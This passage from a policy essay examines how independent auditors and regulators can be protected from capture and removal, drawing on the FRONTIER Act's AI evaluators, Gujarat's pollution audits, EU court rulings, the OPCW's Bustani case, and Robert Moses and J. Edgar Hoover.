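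Wilf-Townsend accepted that the government has good reason to worry about models that make cyberattacks easier. He objected that officials had acted alone and in secret, without published standards, and seemed to have singled out one company although its competitors might be in a similar position.

Private evaluators would have made little difference to the Pentagon dispute, which was about how the military could use Claude, not whether a model had failed a test. They might have helped in June. If an IVO had published an assessment of the two models, outsiders could have compared it with the government's claim. But Lutnick could still have issued the order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would have constrained him more, although he might have avoided it by justifying the order on other grounds, such as ordinary export control.

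### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measure a plant's pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. On paper the safeguards were strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

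*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a reformed system and left the rest under the old rules. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was usually too little to cover a proper audit. Engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

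Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings. The reforms cut false reporting by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution in the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants in the reformed system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

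Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argued that the changes support one another. For example, higher pay does little good without repeat readings, because a plant can still bribe the auditor. The plants also had a reason to care about accurate reports, because the regulator had cut off water or power at about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

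The FRONTIER Act's system is closer to Gujarat's old rules than to the reformed ones.

| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's reforms | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the developer |
| How the fee is set | By the market | Flat rate that covers the work, later adjusted for accuracy | Not specified |
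| Repeat tests | Very few | 20 percent of readings, unannounced | Only if the Under Secretary orders them |

Congress could copy the Gujarat reforms by charging developers a levy, using it to pay IVOs, and assigning IVOs to developers at random. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a handful of developers and few organizations able to test their models. Repeat tests would also be less conclusive than they were in Gujarat. Two teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but competent teams can honestly disagree about whether an AI company has reduced its risks enough.

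### Credit ratings and the White House accord

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when companies pay for the ratings of their own debt. Wilf-Townsend noted that the US financial system's reliance on these agencies contributed to the 2008 crisis. Duflo and colleagues cited two studies of how the conflict affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team monitoring complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

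Reformers have mostly left this conflict in place. In 2002 Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board but did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former SEC chairmen had recommended it. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge upfront, so that a fee would no longer depend on the rating. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives.

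Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are about to hire auditors with even fewer safeguards. On September 29, 2026, the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

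Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have until January 31 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor hired on time may spend its first month without a standard to check against. Because the pledge is voluntary, it does not legally bar a company from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but the President who brokered the accord can now dismiss FTC commissioners.

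### Who can get rid of an evaluator

The FRONTIER Act does not stop a developer from changing IVOs after a critical report. The IVO would in effect serve at the will of the company it investigates, which is the kind of pressure removal protection is meant to prevent. The Under Secretary could address this by rule, for instance by requiring multi-year contracts and making developers explain publicly why they ended one early.

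The Under Secretary can also remove an IVO by revoking its license. Revocation could become a new form of political dismissal, but it would be harder than firing an official at will. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, normally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it starts revocation proceedings. A court can then review the decision. An IVO would have some of the protection that Lisa Cook won at the Federal Reserve, and *Slaughter* probably would not prevent that protection, because a license holder is not a government officer.

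Still, an Under Secretary could use some of the grounds for revocation to hide a political motive. The rule about inadequately controlled models applies only to IVOs that were too lenient, so an Under Secretary could not use it to protect a favored company from a strict IVO, but could claim instead that the IVO's methods were obsolete. AI changes so quickly that critics could describe almost any test as out of date. The bill lets panels of experts advise on revocations, and Congress could strengthen this by requiring the Under Secretary to publish the panels' advice.

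An administration that disliked the system could undermine it without revoking any licenses. Developers must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on work. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for issuing a license, so an Under Secretary could postpone the requirement indefinitely by rejecting every applicant. An Under Secretary could also license only lenient organizations and let developers choose among them.

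### When the government ignores a finding

An accurate report does not guarantee action. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could ignore even an IVO's warning of an imminent catastrophe. For less urgent problems, the bill penalizes developers that refuse access or fail to report, but it sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. The Under Secretary would decide by rule when fixes are mandatory. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

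Freedman responds that other authorities can act if Washington does not. Under the July text, state attorneys general could sue over breaches of the evaluation rules, but states could not impose their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override. The Commerce Department would then be close to the single chokepoint that Freedman warned against. The revised bill that Hashim and colleagues described would leave stronger state laws in force, which fits Freedman's argument much better.

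Congress could instead make an IVO's findings binding, but courts might object. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand government power to a private body. The Supreme Court relied partly on this idea in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) to strike down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the FCC kept final authority. Wilf-Townsend saw signs that the doctrine might be reviving.

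Freedman replied that IVOs would use no government power, because they would only measure and assess, as financial auditors do. That is convincing as long as an official decides what happens after an assessment. It is much less convincing if a failed assessment automatically suspends a model or every recommended fix is mandatory, because a private organization would then decide what a company may do. Congress might reduce the legal risk by letting an IVO's recommendation take effect unless the Under Secretary rejects it in writing within, say, ten days. The government would still make the final decision, and an Under Secretary who wanted to spare a company would have to do so on the record.

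## Removals judged unlawful in Hungary, Latvia and the chemical weapons organisation

Unlike US law after *Slaughter*, European Union law requires member countries to protect some regulators from removal. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, can rule against a government that dismisses one early. The tribunals that hear complaints from employees of international organizations are a weaker check. These courts and tribunals have ruled for a Hungarian privacy regulator, a Latvian central banker and the head of the organization that polices chemical weapons, but only the Latvian got his job back.

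### Hungary's data protection commissioner

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. Parliament could remove him only by a two-thirds vote and on narrow grounds, such as neglecting his duties for more than 90 days, lying about his assets or having a final criminal conviction. A 1995 EU directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence".

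Viktor Orbán's government had a two-thirds majority but did not use this procedure. Instead, Parliament adopted a new constitution with a transitional clause that ended Jóri's term as supervisor two years and nine months early, on the day the constitution took effect, January 1, 2012. A new data protection authority opened the same day under Attila Péterfalvi, whom the President of the Republic had appointed for nine years on the Prime Minister's proposal. Jóri later wrote that he had not known he would be the last person to hold the office (*Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai*, "The Last Days of the Data Protection Commissioner", 2026).

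The European Commission, the EU's executive, sued Hungary. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the government argued before the Court of Justice that independence meant freedom from instructions, not a right for a particular person to keep the post. It added that countries may choose how to organize their authorities, and that Jóri had said he did not want to run the new authority.

The judges replied that freedom from instructions is not enough to make an official independent. An official who knows that the government can end the term early may start to anticipate its wishes, and the judges called this "prior compliance". Hungary could reorganize the office, but it had to let Jóri finish his term, especially since the new authority had the same tasks and took over his files. He had never formally resigned, and the Court did not accept a national constitution as an excuse for breaking EU law.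 The US Congress faces no equivalent restriction when it abolishes an agency.

The Court did not really answer Hungary's argument that, if fear of losing a post compromises independence, the hope of being reappointed might too. Jóri could have been reappointed once.

The government also argued that it could not comply with a ruling against it, because reinstating Jóri would require dismissing Péterfalvi early and so repeating the violation. The Court said that how to comply was a separate question. It declared that Hungary had broken EU law, ordered it to pay the legal costs, and refused to exempt Péterfalvi's appointment from the effects of the ruling. Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* concluded that Jóri should therefore be reinstated.

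He was not reinstated. The judgment came 27 months after he left and less than six months before his term would have ended. Péterfalvi still headed the authority in August 2026, according to Népszava's *A NAIH kimondta* (2026). An AI body's charter could avoid this problem by making every replacement provisional until the courts have ruled on the predecessor's dismissal.

Hungary has since changed governments, and the ruling now helps Péterfalvi, who replaced Jóri. *Itt a névsor, a köztársasági elnök után ők lehetnek Magyar Péter célpontjai* (Németh, 2026), an article on the officials whom the new Prime Minister, Péter Magyar, might try to remove next, covers the data protection authority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, lets a country dismiss the head of such an authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions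 of the job. Magyar therefore cannot lawfully remove Péterfalvi the way Orbán removed Jóri. Hungarians who voted for a change must accept this, including those who think Péterfalvi should never have had the post.

### Latvia's central bank governor

EU law protects the governors of national central banks more explicitly. Article 14.2 of the statute that governs them, which has the same force as the EU treaties, allows a country to remove its governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or has committed serious misconduct. The governor or the European Central Bank (ECB) can challenge the decision directly in the Court of Justice.

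In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, from performing his duties while it investigated him. According to an Advocate General's advisory opinion to the Court of Justice, the office suspected him of influence peddling for the Latvian bank Trasta Komercbanka. Rimšēvičs denied any crime, and both he and the ECB sued.

The judges first held that a temporary ban counted as removal, as The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019) reported. Otherwise a government could evade Article 14.2 by suspending a governor until the term ran out. Courthouse News noted that Rimšēvičs had been due to leave in December 2019. His trial lasted four years beyond that date, so suspending him until the verdict would have had the same effect as dismissing him.

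The Court of Justice accepted that a country may need to suspend a governor during an investigation, but it required "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, which is less than proof. It asked Latvia for supporting documents, and none of those Latvia sent after the hearing provided such indications. The Court therefore annulled the ban on February 26, 2019.

In Jóri's case, the Court had only declared a violation, so Hungary could leave his successor in place. In Rimšēvičs's case, it canceled Latvia's decision itself. Tridimas and Lonardo, in *When can a national measure be annulled by the ECJ?*, called the judgment bold because EU courts normally review the acts of EU authorities and national courts review those of national authorities. The remedy worked, as Rimšēvičs returned to the Bank of Latvia and stayed until his term ended.

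In December 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. He appealed. Before the conviction, the Court of Justice had put him back in charge of the central bank for almost ten months.

The conviction does not show that the 2019 ruling was wrong, because the judges could consider only the evidence Latvia had given them. If investigators already had good evidence, Latvia lost because it failed to produce it. If they did not, Latvia had suspended a central banker on suspicion alone, and a government that disliked a governor's decisions could do the same. A lower standard of evidence would have kept Rimšēvičs out of the bank, but it would also have made it easier for a president to remove someone like Lisa Cook.

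Removal protection also did not shield Rimšēvičs from prosecution. In a second case arising from his trial, the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a governor's legal immunity covers only official acts, which do not include corruption. Drafters of an AI body's charter could copy this arrangement, so that a corrupt tester would keep the post only until prosecutors could show a judge a reasonable amount of evidence.

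The suspension also left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, according to a Reuters report carried by Trend. A national governor sits on the ECB's council in person and chooses any substitute, and the suspension stopped Rimšēvičs from choosing one. In July 2018 the Court ordered Latvia to let him choose one while the case continued. An AI testing body would have the same problem if only its suspended director could approve a report or order a test, so its charter should name a substitute in advance.

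### How the EU court answered the democratic objection

In both cases, unelected judges defended an unelected official against an elected government, which could be criticised as undemocratic. The Court of Justice had already faced this objection in *Commission v Germany* (2010). Each German state had an authority that checked how private companies handled personal data. The state governments supervised these authorities and could in principle cancel or replace their decisions.

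Germany said that this supervision only made sure the authorities obeyed the law. It also argued that democracy required the supervision, because officials who can interfere with citizens and companies must take instructions from a minister, who must answer to parliament, which must answer to the voters. Chief Justice Roberts relied on almost the same chain of accountability in *Slaughter*.

The judges accepted that democracy is one of the EU's founding principles and that a complete lack of parliamentary influence would be "inconceivable". But they thought parliament could have influence without giving ministers control over decisions. Parliament or the government may choose an authority's leaders. Parliament also defines the authority's powers and can require it to report on its work, and courts can strike down its unlawful decisions.

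These controls operate mostly before a decision or after it. Voters who dislike a decision that is lawful but unwise have to persuade the legislature to change the authority's powers or wait until its leaders can be replaced. In the EU, a national parliament cannot abolish the authority's independence, because EU law requires it and no country can repeal that law alone. The Court did not discuss this drawback. It also described the authorities' job as finding a "fair balance" between privacy and the free movement of data, which sounds like the kind of choice that Paul Tucker would leave to politicians.

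The Court was more convincing about why ministers should not supervise these particular authorities. A state government may do business with the company under investigation, want its data for tax collection or policing, or wish to help a large local employer. The EU's data protection supervisor, which had backed the Commission in the case, concluded that an authority must not be part of a government that may be an interested party (EDPS, 2010). The same conflicts arise with AI because governments buy the models, use them for intelligence work and want their own countries' companies to succeed.

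The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended ruling for Germany. He found no sign that the supervision had interfered with the authorities' work and thought the Commission had to prove interference. SCL's *The Independence Illusion* agreed with him. The judges held instead that the mere risk of political influence was enough to rule against Germany.

Requiring proof would have made the rule very hard to enforce, because an official who drops a case to please a minister is unlikely to leave a record of it. But a test based on risk alone rules out good supervision as well as bad. The Court went further in a 2012 case against Austria, which broke the rule because its authority was formally part of the civil service and so could look partial (Peers, 2014).

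### National authorities under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives most of its national overseers weaker protection than privacy regulators have. Article 70 requires each country to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify them. Both must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give these authorities enough money and expert staff, and report to the Commission every two years on whether those resources are adequate.

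Article 70 sets no minimum term for the head of an authority and no grounds for dismissal, so national law determines both. If a minister fired the head of an AI authority over an unwelcome finding, the dismissed head could cite *Commission v Hungary* to argue that nobody can act independently under threat of dismissal. The government could reply that Article 70 does not require "complete" independence, a word the judges stressed in the German case. It could add that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an independent authority for personal data but not for AI.

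In 2016 the Court held that Spain could not end the terms of two telecommunications regulators early just because it was merging their agency into a larger one, unless its law had rules to protect their independence. The Court closely followed its reasoning in Jóri's case, which suggests that the reasoning applies beyond privacy. But it may not extend to Article 70, because EU telecommunications law already limited the grounds for dismissing regulators and Article 70 does not.

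The Act is stricter about high-risk AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections. For these uses, a country must appoint its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The head of that body has for-cause protection, although it is not called that.

### The AI Office inside the Commission

A different overseer, the AI Office, supervises developers of general-purpose models, which include the most powerful models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

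| Overseer | What it oversees | Who can direct its decisions | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority, or a body with equal independence | High-risk AI in policing, border control, courts and elections | Nobody | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the job |
| Other national AI authority | Most other AI systems | Nobody who would compromise its independence, though the limits are unclear | Depends on national law |
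| AI Office | General-purpose models | The Commission | Ordinary rules for Commission staff |

The Commission can move the head of the AI Office, a senior official, to another job without alleging misconduct. The Office would clearly fail the standard the Court used against Austria, but that standard does not apply to it. The Commission also differs from a national ministry because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. A prime minister who wants to protect a national AI company therefore cannot order the Office to stop an investigation.

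Inside the EU, the main danger to the Office is the Commission. The Commission funds European AI and negotiates the EU's trade agreements. It might have to decide in the same month whether to fine an American AI developer and whether to accept US terms in a tariff dispute. An official who pressed for the fine could lose the argument without being dismissed. The US Congress ended a similar combination of roles in nuclear power in 1974.

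Accountability is clearer under this arrangement than under the Court's model for privacy regulators. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote, although it would be very unlikely to do so over one AI model. The Act also creates a panel of independent scientific experts, who may not take instructions from anyone and can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. They cannot impose a penalty or make the Commission act, but their alert would leave a record even if it were ignored.

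In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would expand the Office's supervisory role to cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The proposal would leave Article 70's rule on independence unchanged. Centralising supervision has practical advantages, since few national authorities can hire enough people who understand frontier models. But it would also move decisions about the largest AI companies from authorities that must act independently to an office under political direction.

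### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants under a treaty signed in 1993. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and may not take instructions from any government. The treaty contains no procedure for dismissing the Director-General.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW in May 1997. Member states reappointed him in 2000, a year early, for a second term due to end in May 2005. The United States then turned against him and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war.

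The United States first asked the OPCW's executive council to declare no confidence in Bustani, but the motion fell short of the required two-thirds. The United States then obtained a special session of all member states. On April 22, 2002, they voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end his appointment immediately. The motion passed because abstentions did not count toward the two-thirds requirement. If they had, it would have needed 66 votes.

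Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for dozens of international bodies that accept its jurisdiction. According to the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, he filed his complaint on July 19, less than three months after the vote. Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site that reprinted the judgment, reported that he called the stated reason, "lack of confidence", extremely vague and subjective. He also argued that the member states had given in to political pressure. The OPCW replied that the decision was political and that the tribunal had no power to review it.

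The tribunal ruled for Bustani on July 16, 2003 (Stanič 2004). It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organization's head, and that this protection would mean little if the states that made the appointment could end it at will. The judges did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but said the accused must first have a fair chance to reply before an independent and impartial body, a chance Bustani had not been given.

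Manners and Menand found much the same view of fixed terms in early American law. The treaty's drafters had not mentioned removal, so a lawsuit had to settle the question.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani roughly three years' lost pay, plus €50,000 for the harm to him. He did not return to the OPCW. In July 2002, the month Bustani filed his complaint, the member states had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to succeed him.

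Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the ruling. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organization is both an employee and an officeholder within its structure. If Bustani won only as an employee, member states can still replace their leader if they pay for breaking the contract. On a broader reading, a tribunal can overturn a political decision by an organization's entire membership. The judges' language about independence supports the broader reading, but the outcome was closer to the narrower one.

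### What the ruling implies for an international AI agency

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems and require audits. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favored the idea of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA.

The IAEA's statute gives its Director General a four-year term, places the office under the board's authority, and contains no dismissal clause. If governments copied that wording for an AI agency, they would recreate the gap that led to Bustani's case. They would also have to accept the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction or set up their own court, since a dismissed director might otherwise have nowhere to challenge the decision.

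Even with a tribunal, the *Bustani* remedy would hardly deter a large country. Three years of one official's salary is very little money to a government that wants to stop an inspection of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The charter would need to let the director stay in office until the tribunal had ruled, as Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve, or at least prevent member states from appointing a permanent successor before then. The tribunal should have to rule within weeks, because a director who really had falsified an inspection would keep control of the inspectors in the meantime.

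Few countries have companies that can build frontier models, and most of the others will depend on those countries for access. Many governments would therefore probably abstain in a dispute between the director and a leading AI power, as 43 did in the 2002 vote. If the charter required two-thirds of all members to vote for dismissal, those abstentions would in effect count as votes to keep the director. A bad director would also be very hard to remove when most governments did not care enough to take part. The charter could instead let a simple majority dismiss the director once an independent panel had found serious misconduct, and require two-thirds of all members in every other case.

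No charter can stop a powerful member from leaving or withholding its money. The United States paid about a fifth of the OPCW's budget in 2002, and even states that had no complaint about Bustani had reason to worry about the organization's future if he stayed. An AI agency could reduce this pressure by collecting several years' contributions in advance. But it would also need access to models and computing centers in the countries most likely to object to its findings, and those governments could refuse to admit inspectors even if they had no power to remove the director.

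## Robert Moses and J. Edgar Hoover: how officials became nearly unremovable

Governments removed András Jóri and José Bustani even though the law was on the officials' side. By contrast, elected leaders found it very hard to remove Robert Moses and J. Edgar Hoover when they wanted them out. Moses built much of New York's road network and held power there for 44 years, and Hoover led the FBI for nearly 48. Both men are famous because they were exceptional, so their careers are good evidence of how officials become entrenched but not of how often it happens.

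### Moses at the Triborough Bridge Authority

New York State created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge linking Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens. The authority could sell bonds and repay investors from tolls. Moses joined its board in 1934, became chairman in 1936, and later merged it with the agencies that ran the city's other toll bridges and tunnels. He held as many as twelve state and city posts at once, none of them elected.

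The authority's three members served fixed terms that ended in different years, and the mayor who appointed them could not dismiss them at will. The New York State Senate's *Removal of authority members* (2014) gives the current rule, which allows removal only for inefficiency, breach of fiduciary duty, neglect of duty or misconduct. The member must first get a copy of the charges, at least ten days' notice and a hearing. Members could also be removed on charges in Moses's day, and in early 1934 Mayor Fiorello La Guardia tried a commissioner for corruption, removed him, and gave Moses the seat.

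Money made Moses much more secure than a fixed term alone would have. Traffic exceeded every forecast, and Triborough collected tens of millions of dollars a year in tolls while the city and state were usually short of cash. Legislators can discipline an ordinary agency by cutting its budget, but Triborough did not depend on them for money. Its projects also gave contractors and construction unions a good reason to defend Moses.

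Under the current statute, the New York State Senate's *Triborough bridge and tunnel authority*, the authority lasts at least five years and ends only once it has paid all its debts, when most of its property passes to the city. This resembles a sunset clause, which ends a body or power on a set date unless legislators renew it, but the authority can postpone its end by borrowing more. Moses spent toll revenue on new projects instead of paying off the bonds, and the authority still exists.

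The bonds also protected Triborough's powers. In the New York State Senate's *Agreement of the state*, New York promises bondholders that, until they are repaid, it will not limit the authority's right to run its crossings and collect the tolls it needs. It also promises not to allow certain competing bridges and tunnels. The US Constitution's Contract Clause bars states from passing laws that impair contracts, so a legislature that tried to limit these powers risked losing in court. Moses wrote the promises to bondholders himself, according to 99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #12*, a podcast episode on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of him.

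None of this gave Moses a personal right to the job, and a mayor could have refused to reappoint him when a term ended. But a mayor who opposed him in one post might need his help in another, and a governor could not easily remove him from city jobs. For years he got his way by threatening to resign from several posts at once.

### How Moses lost power in 1968

In 1962 Moses made that threat to Governor Nelson Rockefeller, who accepted his resignation from the state posts. Moses had already given up his city jobs to run the 1964 World's Fair, which lost money and ruined his reputation. He was left with Triborough and an informal role representing the city and state on highways.

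John Lindsay, who became mayor in 1966, wanted to merge Triborough with the city's transit authority and spend its surplus on the subways. Moses replied that the bond contracts forbade it, and Lindsay's bill died in committee. Lindsay ended Moses's highway role and put his own appointee on the Triborough board, but Moses and an ally outvoted the appointee two to one. Moses's term ran until 1970, when Lindsay might no longer have been mayor.

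Rockefeller wanted the tolls too, for a regional transport system, and he was in a much stronger position. The bondholders could realistically sue only through their trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, which the governor's family controlled and his brother David ran. Rockefeller also led Moses to expect a place in the merged agency, now the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). Moses had calculated that it would run large deficits, but he kept the figures to himself and campaigned for the merger.

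Chase did sue, but the Rockefeller brothers negotiated a settlement in February 1968, and its terms were sealed. As 99% Invisible retells Caro's account, the bondholders accepted the merger as lawful, and the MTA's board replaced Triborough's. On March 1 Moses lost power and became a consultant with a salary and a limousine but no authority. Nearly all the legal experts Caro consulted thought a vigorous lawsuit would have won. Triborough could then have stayed independent until it redeemed about $367 million in bonds. Caro never learned what Chase got in return for settling.

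A later case supports those experts. In 1962, New York and New Jersey promised to restrict the use of Port Authority revenue for rail transit. They later repealed the promise because they wanted to move commuters out of their cars. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the repeal violated the Contract Clause. A state may impair its own contract only if doing so is "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose", and the Court thought the states could have pursued their plan without a total repeal. Rockefeller's aim was similar, although a judge might have treated a merger more leniently than a repeal.

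Governor Rockefeller got rid of Moses by taking away the board he controlled, much as Viktor Orbán's government replaced the office that Jóri held. The bond contracts could have prevented this only if Chase, which Rockefeller's brother ran, had been determined to enforce them. Democratic control over Moses should not have depended on that family connection. Triborough's board now consists entirely of the MTA's own members, and the authority has contributed more than $10 billion to public transport since the merger, which is probably a better use of the money than more highways.

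### Where historians dispute Caro

Caro's *The Power Broker* still shapes most accounts of Moses, but historians have challenged parts of it. Tropics of Meta's *Dog Days Classics* (2011) describes three exhibitions in 2007 and a book edited by Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson that re-evaluated Moses's career. History News Network's *Robert Caro* reported that some historians and planners were defending Moses as New York boomed again, but Caro saw no reason to change his view. He still defended his subtitle, which refers to "the Fall of New York", in Streetsblog NYC's *Robert Caro Stands By His Power Broker Sub-Title and Here's Why* (2019).

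The best-known factual dispute is about the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Caro wrote that Moses ordered them built low to keep buses, and the poor Black and Puerto Rican New Yorkers who might ride them, away from Jones Beach. According to Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, the story came from Sidney Shapiro, who had worked for Moses. A scholar quoted by History News Network called Moses a "structural racist" but argued that parkways already excluded commercial traffic and that parkways elsewhere had low bridges too.

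These disputes are mostly about what Moses built and why, so they do little to weaken Caro's explanation of how he kept his posts. But they are a reason to be careful with the idea that nobody could stop him. Moses was easier to overrule than to remove. The War Department blocked the bridge he wanted between Brooklyn and Manhattan's southern tip, and the city rejected his Lower Manhattan Expressway in 1964.

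Smith (2025), in *When did the media go wrong*, reported a broader criticism of Caro: Marc Dunkelman's book *Why Nothing Works* blames him for helping to lead American journalism astray. Dunkelman worries more broadly that Americans have become so suspicious of powerful officials that government struggles to build anything. A legislature determined to prevent another Moses could make the same mistake with AI and create a regulator too weak to stop a dangerous model.

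### Why no president fired Hoover

Hoover had no fixed term, no removal protection and no independent source of revenue. The Attorney General appointed him in May 1924 and could have dismissed him at any time, but Hoover served under eight presidents and was still director when he died in May 1972.

The popular explanation for Hoover's long tenure is that he blackmailed politicians with the FBI's secret files. Beverly Gage, a Yale historian whose biography *G-Man* appeared in 2022, agrees that he was skilled at blackmail and intimidation but doubts that they explain his 48 years in office. She argued that Hoover needed "support from both above and below", and had it (quoted in The Washington Times, 2022). The writer who quoted her, who had written his own book on the FBI's secrets, replied that Hoover's use of the files to secure his job was "more than legend".

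Hoover's biographer Beverly Gage said in WBUR's *Understanding J. Edgar Hoover's America* (2022) that he was more popular than most people now remember. According to Michigan Public (2022), her biography suggests that presidents, members of Congress and a good part of the public knew much of what he was doing and approved of it until almost the end of his life. But some of that popularity depended on secrecy. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradoxical Life of J. Edgar Hoover, with Beverly Gage* notes that he became one of the most reviled Americans after revelations of his abuses, including his persecution of Martin Luther King Jr.

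Gage's explanation and the traditional one probably apply to different situations. A president who liked Hoover's work or found his information useful had no reason to fire him, regardless of the files. The files mattered more when a president wanted him gone. History News Network's *Beverly Gage on J. Edgar Hoover* reports that by the fall of 1971 even Richard Nixon, a longtime friend, had set out to fire Hoover. Nixon did not go through with it. On White House recordings from that October, he worried that Hoover might bring others down with him, including Nixon himself.

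Federal employees normally had to retire at 70, but President Lyndon Johnson waived the rule for Hoover in 1964. An official who serves at will can therefore still become entrenched, and *Slaughter* does not remove that danger.

### The ten-year limit

Congress began planning for Hoover's departure while he was still in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018), a 1968 law required the President to appoint future directors with the Senate's consent. The Senate had passed the proposal twice before, but the House had not. In 1976 Congress added a ten-year term limit, which would have required Hoover to leave in 1934. The law's text, reproduced in *The Position of FBI Director*, bars a second term and applies the government's retirement-age rules to directors.

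Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) concluded that Congress saw the ten-year term as both a maximum, to prevent another Hoover, and a minimum, to discourage presidents from interfering in investigations. Ten years is longer than two presidential terms, so a director would normally serve under more than one president.

The fixed term has legal force only as a maximum. The statute puts no conditions on dismissal, and presidents have not treated the term itself as protection against removal. *Slaughter* has since confirmed that view for executive officers.

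| Director | Years in office | How the job ended |
|---|---|---|
| Clarence Kelley | 1973–1978 | Retired |
| William Webster | 1978–1987 | Left to run the CIA |
| William Sessions | 1987–1993 | Dismissed by Bill Clinton |
| Louis Freeh | 1993–2001 | Resigned |
| Robert Mueller | 2001–2013 | Term expired after a two-year extension |
| James Comey | 2013–2017 | Dismissed by Donald Trump |
| Christopher Wray | 2017–2025 | Resigned |

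Clinton dismissed Sessions after a Justice Department office reported on his conduct. Senator Orrin Hatch called the administration's reasons "vague", but the Senate confirmed a successor within three weeks. Comey had more than six years left in his term when Trump dismissed him. Trump said he was acting on the Attorney General's recommendation. Critics had objected to Comey's handling of an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, but the FBI was also investigating possible links between Trump's campaign and Russia. The dismissal did not end the Russia investigation, because the Justice Department appointed Mueller as special counsel eight days later.

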